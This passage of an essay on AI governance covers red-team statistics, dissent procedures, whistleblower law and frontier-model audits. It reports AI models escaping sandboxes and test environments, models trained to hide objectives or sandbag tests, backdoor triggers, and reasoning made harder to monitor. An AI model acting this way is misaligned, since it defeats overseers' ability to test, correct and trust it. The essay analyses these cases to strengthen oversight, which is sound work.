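This scale seems sensible, but Anthropic wrote it after the dispute, and on Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon finding would rank at or near the bottom. The red team and the builders should agree on the grades before anyone has a result to defend, and someone other than the builders should apply them. Anthropic later disclosed that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it. The company rated the incident low severity, which may well be right, but it was grading its own product.

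### What 300 clean attempts prove

Suppose Larkfield's red team tries 300 times to get Heron to help with a break-in, and Heron never does. The launch team will want to write "no failures found", which is true, but the board will learn very little from it.

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none of the 300 succeeds is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/300, or 1%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 1% is the 95% upper bound, meaning that any higher success rate would have produced 300 unsuccessful attempts less than one time in 20. At a rate of 1%, a million uses would lead to about 10,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, Larkfield would need about three million attempts without a success.

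The sum depends on some assumptions that red-teaming tends to break:

- **The attempts are independent.** If the 300 attempts are really ten ideas, each reworded 30 times, Larkfield may have learned little more than ten attempts would teach it. The upper bound for ten clean attempts is 26%.
- **The attempts resemble the uses.** Most of a million users have no interest in burglary, so 10,000 is probably far too high for them. Criminals are another matter, because they look for the attack that works and then repeat it.
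- **The judge notices every failure.** A judge who misses half of them doubles the bound to 2%.
- **Heron stays the same.** After an update, the 300 attempts describe a model that is no longer on sale.

Fable 5 illustrates the second problem. By this formula, 2,000 clean submissions to the private bounty give an upper bound of 0.15% on the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The UK institute's testers still got answers to hacking questions within hours. The bound was valid only for people like the bounty hunters, using the same tools on the same tasks.

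If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A company should therefore report both the chance that one message succeeds and the chance that a determined person succeeds in a day or a week.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

It takes two teams to estimate how many faults remain unfound. Suppose that team A finds 40 faults in Heron and team B, working separately, finds 30, including 12 that A also found. B has then found 30% of the faults on A's list. If B is equally good at finding the faults that A missed, B's 30 faults are 30% of the total, and the total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so 42 remain unfound.

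Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate is rough even under ideal conditions. With only 12 shared faults, a standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 65 to 130.

A more serious problem is that some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose Heron has 20 easy faults and 180 hard ones. Team A finds 16 easy and 24 hard, and team B finds 12 easy and 18 hard. If they search independently within each group, the expected overlap is 9.6 easy faults and 2.4 hard ones, or 12 in all. The teams would report the same figures as before and estimate 100 faults, when the true total is 200 and 142 remain unfound.

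Red teams are especially prone to this error because they read the same papers and try the same tricks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found groups of nearly identical attacks that worked on several models and many tasks. When both teams begin with the well-known tricks, their lists overlap heavily and the estimate comes out too low.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If A looks only at hacking and B mainly at fraud, they will find few of the same faults, however thorough they are. Both teams also need to attack the same version, because if the builders fix A's faults before B starts, B can find none of them and the formula divides by zero. And the teams need to agree on what counts as one fault, since 30 prompts that exploit a single weakness could be counted as 30 faults or as one. I would not use the estimate if the teams had different briefs. If they had the same brief,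 I would treat it as a probable minimum, which is still better to show a board than a list of 58 faults with no indication that there may be others.

### The charge of theatre

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI red-teaming was close to security theatre, meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them, at least when companies and governments offered it as the answer to every risk. They examined six exercises, on models including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. All six found problems, but none led the company to withhold the model. Examples of the harmful behaviour were published for only three, and outsiders often could not tell whether the company had dealt with the risks. Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red-teaming was, who should do it or how capable an attacker to assume.

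A red-team exercise can be genuine even if the release goes ahead, since the company may have fixed what the red team found. Feffer and colleagues also acknowledged that in all six cases red-teaming exposed behaviour that more systematic tests had missed. They proposed a list of questions to answer in writing before, during and after an exercise, such as which version is under test, how much risk is acceptable and who is in charge of the fix. Anthropic answered many of these in its account of the Fable 5 tests, including what the testers could not do. The account is much better than anything Feffer and colleagues had to work with, although Anthropic still chose the tasks and wrote the account itself.

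Majumdar and colleagues complain instead that AI red teams attack the model and ignore everything around it. They want red-teaming at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement, with lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the relevant field on the team. At the first stage, the team might ask whether the problem needs AI. Later it would look at how the product could fail among real users and the incentives inside the company.

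Microsoft's red team gives a partial reply in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), where it describes its job as imitating real attacks on complete products, beyond testing the model alone. The Fable 5 testers likewise attacked a model together with its classifiers. But none of the tests in the table examined how Anthropic decides on a release, and a company with excellent classifiers can still routinely launch products before it has the test results.

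A red team that may question anything, as Majumdar and colleagues want, risks the criticism that Feffer and colleagues made, that nobody can say what it was looking for or whether it succeeded. I think a red-team exercise on an organisation needs as definite a target as one on a model. Larkfield could ask a few trusted people to work out, on paper, how Heron might reach the public despite five break-ins, given ordinary circumstances such as a tight deadline, an ambiguous score and an executive who is travelling. They would probably find some of the combinations in the previous section's table within a morning. Whether staff follow the written procedure is a separate question for an audit.

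### Fixing the fault or fixing the example

After the UK institute's testers broke GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking with six hours of work, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder reported that the institute could not confirm that the final version worked, because the version it received for testing had a configuration problem. OpenAI may have fixed the safeguards completely, but nobody outside the company could know without an independent retest.

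A system can also pass a retest and still be vulnerable to similar attacks. After the dispute over Amazon's finding, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more innocent requests. US government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. But the 99% figure applies to only one technique, and an attacker who reads about the fix will try another. In every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, the UK institute found jailbreaks that worked across hacking tasks. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones, according to the security vendor Penligent.

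For GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI changed how it trained the model to resist attack, rather than only repairing individual examples. It reported that the model refused 91.5% of the hacking jailbreaks in its test set, up from 59% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it also replayed old jailbreaks, which can show whether a repair has lasted, and ran new rounds of automated attacks. Only new attacks can show whether the builders understood the weakness. The refusal figures come from OpenAI's own tests, so results from an outside team using new attacks would be more convincing.

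Builders learn most when they have to explain why an attack worked. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that a team ask, without blaming anyone, what it did or failed to do that could lead to failure in real conditions. When Anthropic's staff got a model to misbehave by giving it a villain to play, the useful finding was that the model's tendency to help could override its training to be harmless. Engineers who understand this can look for the same conflict in places the red team never tried. If a team receives only a spreadsheet of 40 successful prompts shortly before a launch, its engineers will probably add the prompts to the training data and run them again.

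A company can make the second course harder. It can withhold a quarter of the successful attacks from the builders and use them in the retest, much as Gray Swan planned to keep its leaderboard private so that nobody could tune a model to it. It can also have the builders watch some of the attacks as they happen, and refuse to close a finding until someone has written down which assumption was wrong. Writing that down takes an hour or two, and it is very hard to do for a fault that someone has only patched.

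## Letting staff contest decisions

Larkfield's engineers may know that launching Heron is a mistake before any red team does, because they wrote the hurried code or heard an executive promise the date. A challenge process is meant to get that knowledge to whoever decides. A company can invite objections before a decision by appointing a critic or asking everyone to imagine that the plan has failed. It can also protect uninvited objections by giving staff a right to stop work and a private line to the board. Invited objections are easier to organise, and psychologists have tested them in experiments, but uninvited ones matter more when managers have already made up their minds.

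### Appointing a critic

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a plan, regardless of their own opinion of it. Larkfield would choose one several days before the release meeting and give them the plan and the test results. The advocate would write a critique of the plan's assumptions, such as the assumption that the ten simulated networks resemble real ones, and the plan's owner would answer each point in writing. The job should rotate so that no one gets a reputation for pessimism.

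In a 1990 meta-analysis, management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy. In a typical experiment, people received an expert's recommendation on a business problem, and some also saw a critique of it, before making their own judgement. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that earlier research found similar gains from dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also presents a rival plan built on different assumptions.

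These experiments compared the technique with a weak alternative, an expert whom nobody questioned. Schwenk's result is a good reason to have a critic rather than none, but it doesn't show whether a colleague who is playing the role of critic helps as much as one who sincerely disagrees.

*How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment by Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, that compared sincere dissent with playing devil's advocate. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case, and the researchers had written all the other people's arguments in advance. Each participant favored a low award and learned that two others agreed. A third, person B, either agreed as well or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that B meant it, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's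 arguments were identical in both cases. When the participants listed their thoughts afterwards, the devil's advocate had prompted mainly thoughts that supported their original view.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) measured how many solutions people produced and how good they were, and varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. In one version the group knew the advocate believed the assigned position, in another they knew the advocate rejected it, and in a third they didn't know. The authentic dissenter did better than all three. Surprisingly, this included the advocate who was known to disagree sincerely, so the assignment alone seems to have weakened the effect. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with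 someone who is pretending.

Those experiments relied on scripted arguments, but a German team found much the same in live discussion. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups that used a devil's advocate.

So an assigned critic is better than none, but Larkfield should look first for people who really disagree. It could ask everyone for a private written estimate of the danger before the meeting, then invite whoever is furthest from the rest to speak early, and in their own name. Making a sincere sceptic the official devil's advocate would probably lose the benefit of their sincerity. Nemeth adds that a lone challenger can free others to speak even when the challenger is wrong. However, none of these experiments reproduced the main difficulty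 of dissenting at a company, which is that the dissenter has to go on working there afterwards.

### Imagining that the launch has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for people who have doubts about a plan but do not want to seem disloyal. At Larkfield it would take about an hour:

1. The leader announces that a year has passed and the Heron launch was a disaster.
2. Everyone spends a few minutes alone, writing down why.
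3. Each person in turn reads out one reason, with the leader going last, until the lists run out.
4. The team picks the most serious reasons and gives each one to a named person, with a date for reporting back.

Klein promoted the method in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. He cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Many management guides have repeated the figure.

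Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain past or future events, which they described as either certain or merely possible. People gave longer explanations for events they took as certain, and more of their reasons were specific incidents. Setting the event in the past added little. The researchers did not measure whether the reasons were correct, study teams with a real project, or find out whether a longer list of reasons leads anyone to change a plan.

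In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem more directly. They asked students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the experiment could not show whether a premortem would also reduce confidence in a good one.

A premortem is still worthwhile because it takes only an hour and gives junior staff permission to say unwelcome things. The 1989 result suggests that the leader should say flatly that the launch failed, since asking "what might go wrong?" produced shorter answers.

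### A written argument and a team to oppose it

Operators in the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries often have to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Larkfield's safety case might claim that Heron cannot break into four of the ten networks, that its safeguards would block most attempts if it could, and that staff would notice the rest within an hour. An opposing team would receive the same evidence and try to show that each claim is false or unsupported. The decision-maker should receive the team's opinion unedited. The team should be free to conclude that it is "not persuaded" without having to prove that Heron is dangerous.

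The crash of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, shows why the opposition is needed. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. Outside advisers paid to check the safety case did not stop this.

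Anthropic has a standing team for this sort of opposition. The alignment stress-testing team, led by Evan Hubinger, looks for weaknesses in the company's methods of making models behave as intended. In a 2024 paper, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger, then showed that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In 2025 the team reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4 sabotaging people's work, and Anthropic published the review with the report. Publication matters a good deal because the reviewers work for the company whose argument they were judging, and it lets readers see how strongly the team challenged that argument.

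### Challenger and the burden of proof

Who bears the burden of proof can matter more than which procedure a company uses. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing temperatures were forecast, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would be too stiff to seal. Hot gas had got past the seals on the coldest previous launch, at 53°F, and the engineers recommended waiting until it was at least that warm.

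NASA's managers objected strongly. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's people left the call to confer, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided in favor of the launch without polling the engineers. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and its crew of seven died.

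Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. At a normal review, the contractor had to show that the rocket was ready. The burden of proof was reversed, as it was at the meetings about Columbia's foam 17 years later.

The engineers could not meet the new standard with the data they had. Their charts mainly covered flights with damaged seals, and one of those flights had been on a warm day, so temperature looked like a weak explanation. The commission later included the flights without seal damage and found that heat or gas had affected the seals on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the decision, argued that the managers broke no rules and honestly found the engineers'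 case too weak by NASA's usual standards.

If Vaughan is right, more polite managers would not have prevented the Challenger disaster. When the evidence is weak, whether a launch goes ahead depends on whether objectors must prove it unsafe or the launch team must prove it safe. Larkfield should decide in writing who carries that burden, long before it has a launch date. It might require that a release wait whenever test results are inconclusive, and that anyone who wants to go ahead sign a statement of why it is safe.

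OpenAI's executives faced a similar choice in 2026. That July, the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress that relays this account from the New York Times. Nobody has shown that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in, but apparently the default was to carry on unless the employees could justify slowing down.

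### A right to stop work

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who spots a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they cannot fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that workstation. Workers pull the cord often, and most pulls disrupt production very little, so nobody needs courage to do it.

Stopping an AI project is expensive because costly computers stand idle, but engineers save a training run at intervals and can usually resume it from the last save. Larkfield could let any member of its testing and security staff halt a training run, a test or a release for 48 hours if they reasonably believe it is dangerous. Only someone outside the project could lift the halt early, and they would have to give written reasons. Staff would not be penalized for a halt that proved unnecessary. The board would see a count of halts each quarter and should be worried if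 a year passes without any.

The rule about who can lift a halt is the part most likely to fail. A right to refuse does little if a manager can get someone else to sign. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger, so his superior in Utah signed it instead.

According to the lawmakers' letter that Constantin reported, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by late October 2026. Companies can pause work like this when their leaders want to, but a staff right to stop work has to function even when leaders would rather continue.

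### Confidential reports and California's law

Staff need a way to raise objections about their managers without going through them. An employee should be able to write anonymously to a named outside director and receive a case number, so that the director can ask further questions without learning who the employee is. The director needs a budget for an investigator and a deadline for replying. Anonymity is hard to protect at a frontier company, because a report about an obscure test may narrow the possible authors to the few people who ran it.

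Anthropic's 2025 safety policy let staff report breaches anonymously and committed the company to investigate the reports, record its response to those it confirmed, and update the board on serious cases and general trends. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would prevent staff from raising safety concerns in public. Employees had reason to want that promise in writing, because Vox had revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox's report.

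California put part of this into law with SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The act bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for disclosing a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, brief their officers and directors every quarter, and send the reporter a monthly update, which doesn't quite guarantee an answer but is much better than no response.

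In court, SB 53 puts most of the burden of proof on the developer. An employee has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

The act has two large gaps. First, it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a danger must rely on California's more general whistleblower law. Second, it protects disclosures only to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate. This list omits outside evaluators, although safety staff at frontier companies now talk to them as part of the job.

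### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

The trouble seems to have started with a leak to The Information, a technology news site, which published an article on September 1 about a technique behind OpenAI's new Astra model that was said to make its reasoning harder for people to monitor. OpenAI set out to find the source. Its security team called the three into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers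 Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in messages set to disappear. At the time, Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, one of two organisations OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the break-in.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 9 it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the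 company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also released an internal memo in which a research leader denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns.

The three replied with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on October 8. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny being the source of the leak and say that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit models that nobody can monitor. Their individual accounts describe three rather different cases:

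- **Korbak** was told that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He got no details and nothing in writing, and a security guard walked him out. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still making up its policies for the investigation as it went along.
- **Balesni** was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable, which he could hardly do without talking to outsiders. He says that board members and senior executives knew of the work, that he checked with his managers and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
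- **Wang** was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

An outsider can't tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and disappearing messages on private phones make it hard to prove what was or wasn't shared. The company may also hold evidence it cannot publish without revealing its secrets. But it gave one public explanation for three people whose accounts barely overlap. If Korbak is right that he received no written reasons, he could not have answered the charge even in private. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, noted that the company had not disclosed its specific reasons. Twenty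 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, were still asking on October 29 what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They asked for answers by November 13.

The law probably offers the three little help as whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, pointed out that California protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private outsiders or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes his view that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to those outsiders or the press. The three mainly claim that they were doing work their employer had approved, rather than whistleblowing.

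They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of the four organisations carrying out its embedded assessments. Their other fear, that colleagues would become afraid to speak, is harder to check from outside. The evidence so far is mostly their own word, but it is plausible, since colleagues saw three people lose their jobs without learning exactly what was and wasn't allowed.

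OpenAI had already had a similar dispute over what staff could properly share with outsiders. In April 2024 it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what either had leaked (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

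### Written rules for talking to evaluators

Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Any company should have such rules in place before it brings in evaluators.

Suppose that an evaluator asks one of Larkfield's testers whether the new version of Heron hides more of its reasoning than the old one. If the only rule is to protect "sensitive information", a careful tester says nothing and the evaluator misses something important. A bolder tester answers and may lose a job over it. Written rules could settle the matter in advance:

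- **People.** The company names the staff who may speak to the evaluator, and says whether the evaluator may approach anyone else.
- **Topics.** Staff may discuss test results, incidents and known weaknesses freely. They need clearance for design details, from a named person who must answer the same day.
- **Channels.** Staff use a company channel that keeps a record, and the rules say plainly whether private phones and disappearing messages are allowed.
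- **Corrections.** Anyone who thinks the company has misled the evaluator may tell the evaluator so, without asking permission.
- **Discipline.** An employee accused of breaking the rules gets the charge in writing and a chance to reply, and someone outside the employee's chain of command decides.

The rules should also state that they do not limit legally protected reports to the authorities. Under these rules, the tester could tell the evaluator that Heron does hide more of its reasoning, and ask for clearance before explaining how.

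Same-day clearance matters because visits can be short. METR and Redwood Research had only six days at OpenAI, and each two-day wait for approval would have used up a third of that. Record-keeping is harder to get right, because staff will be less frank with an evaluator if their managers can read every message. Larkfield could have its internal auditors hold the record and open it only when someone makes a specific complaint. This would also give an accused employee better evidence than memory.

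## Commissioning an outside audit

Larkfield may learn little from an audit if it hires evaluators to answer the wrong question, even if it gives its staff excellent rules for talking to them. The company and its auditor settle most of what an audit can prove when they write the contract.

### A model, a claim or a company

In an audit of a model, the auditor tests what one system does. The auditor might find, for example, that the version of Heron on sale on March 1 broke into three of ten simulated networks. In an audit of a safety claim, the auditor checks whether the evidence supports the company's written argument, such as Larkfield's safety case, and may never use the model itself. An audit of a whole company covers everything the company builds and how it makes decisions, including unreleased models, computing hardware, security and whether managers follow their own rules.

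People tend to read a good result for a model as a good result for the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI and 47 co-authors, describes several ways this can mislead, all of which could happen at Larkfield. The auditor might test the public Heron while Larkfield's engineers use an internal version with wider permissions. Someone might loosen a filter the day after the tests. Heron might refuse to plan a break-in, yet help a criminal who splits the job into harmless-looking pieces across several chats. Or the public service might be well defended while the model's weights sit on a badly protected server. The last risk is realistic, since thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

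An audit of the whole company would reveal the most about its safety culture, but is the rarest kind. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier company's safety culture.

### Drawing up the commission

Larkfield should first write down, in one sentence, the question it wants the audit to answer, and note who will rely on the answer. "Did Larkfield apply its own threshold for network attacks before it released Heron?" has a yes or no answer, while "Is Heron safe?" is too vague for anyone to answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says companies bring in outsiders to confirm their claims, to add an independent method and to supply missing expertise. A company that only lacks expertise can hire consultants or a red team and keep the results private. If it wants customers or regulators to believe a claim, it needs an auditor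 who can publish.

An audit's criteria define what counts as a pass. Nobody has yet written a detailed, generally accepted set for frontier AI, so Brundage and his colleagues propose drawing them from laws, industry practice, the company's own promises and expert judgement. They also want auditors to register their questions, measures and pass thresholds before seeing any results, as many scientists do, so that nobody can change the thresholds afterwards.

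The scope should list what the auditor may examine, what is excluded and why. It should also be flexible, because an auditor who finds odd entries in Heron's test logs may have to follow them into another team's files. A company can easily satisfy a very narrow scope and still leave its worst risks unexamined.

Auditors can be given different levels of access. An auditor with black-box access sends the model messages and reads its replies. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and the internal activity that produces each answer, and grey-box access falls in between. Auditors often need versions that customers never get, such as Heron without its safeguards, to learn how much harm could result if the safeguards failed. They also need incident reports, minutes of the release meeting and time with staff. Deep access also creates risks when the test involves hacking. After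 incidents in outside cyber evaluations of its models in 2026, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of such tests, isolates them, handles passwords, decides when to stop and reports anything that goes wrong.

Hardly anyone can judge all of a hacking test, a biological-weapons test and a set of board minutes, so Brundage and his colleagues want a lead auditor who hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole report. The lead should own no shares in the company. This is difficult because many people who understand frontier models once worked at frontier companies and still hold their stock. As a compromise, recent employees could do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction, with their holdings disclosed.

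The auditor needs enough time to investigate unexpected findings. The auditor should also state which model version and safeguards each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion should lapse when any of these change. As with internal audits, a yearly review may be enough for governance but not for models, and only automated monitoring can keep up with daily changes to filters and settings.

Larkfield and the auditor both have secrets to protect. Larkfield can ask the auditor to work on its premises or on monitored laptops, and can show the most sensitive files to only one or two members of the audit team. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams" in this way. The auditor needs to keep its private tests away from Larkfield's developers.

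An auditor and a company on good terms are most likely to fall out over publication. Brundage and his colleagues propose sending the full report to the board and senior executives and letting the company publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. The company can correct factual errors in the draft, and the final record should show its objections and how the auditor dealt with them. If they still disagree, an arbitrator should decide quickly, because a long dispute over access or wording helps whichever side prefers silence. When a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst and say so in the report, as financial auditors do.

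### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same reassuring conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such audits apart.

| Level | Time and access | Main work | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions; some internal documents | Private tests, limited red-teaming, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies and safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
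| 2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents | Repeating some of the company's own tests; checking that the tested model is the one in use; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to every model; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen; accounting for computing power | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware |
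| 4, very high | Continuous; several independently chosen teams; inspections at short notice | Hardware checks; tamper-evident logs; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

Brundage and his colleagues recommend level 1 as the current minimum for every frontier developer, and they want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. They suggest that the leaders might include, for example, any company that had produced a system in the past year that was no more than three months behind the best. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

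At level 1 the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, and some other industries would not call this an audit. At level 2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the samples are typical and that nobody is lying. Only the top two levels are meant to catch a company that sets out to deceive. Brundage and his colleagues think that a very skeptical party should not rely even on level 3 when the stakes are very high.

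One method for catching deception is compute accounting. Suppose Larkfield's chips could have done 100 million hours of work last year, and its declared training runs and customer traffic account for 80 million. The other 20 million hours may have been idle time, or they may have gone into a model that nobody showed the auditor. It is technically hard at present to tell which. Random checks of logs, comparisons of public and private documents, and bounties for whistleblowers would help the auditor find out.

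While audits are voluntary, a dishonest company will choose level 1, which cannot catch it, and then advertise that it passed an audit. Printing the level on the report helps only if readers know what the number means. Auditors may also have to worry about deception by the model itself. In January, Brundage and his colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit, and a few months have since passed.

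### What auditors miss without the right access

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective deliberately trained into a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained the model on invented documents about biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit those biases, and further training taught it to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

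Some of the experiment's techniques were simple. An investigator could make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or continue raw text outside a conversation. A model may then reveal things it has learned to hide when it speaks as the assistant. An ordinary chat window allows neither technique, so an auditor with only a customer's account could not have tried them.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives little weight to the three-out-of-four success rate. The planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, so METR found it unsurprising that auditors caught it, especially those who could see the training data. The experiment provides little evidence about whether auditors would catch something rare or subtle.

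The auditors did much worse in a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) by Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one can, and a model that sandbags could hide a dangerous ability. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three honest ones with odd habits, such as switching languages, meant to attract suspicion. A team of three or four auditors had to tell the two kinds apart.

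For the first 160 working hours, the auditors could read transcripts, question the models and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and judged two correctly, which was still worse than chance.

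That score understates how useful permission to train was. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved honest models too, which is why the auditors still struggled to tell which models had been sandbagging. But an auditor checking whether Heron can break into networks cares more about what it can do than about why it did badly before. The evidence comes from one team of auditors and a handful of models, and deliberately planted sandbagging may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model develops by itself.

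*AuditBench* replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which allowed many more trials. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and compared 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as raw text, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internal workings helped on some of the easier targets but made results worse on the harder ones. For the best-concealed group, no tool added more than about two percentage points. The agent was also allowed ten guesses per investigation, which is generous, since a human auditor who made nine false accusations out of ten would struggle to get more work.

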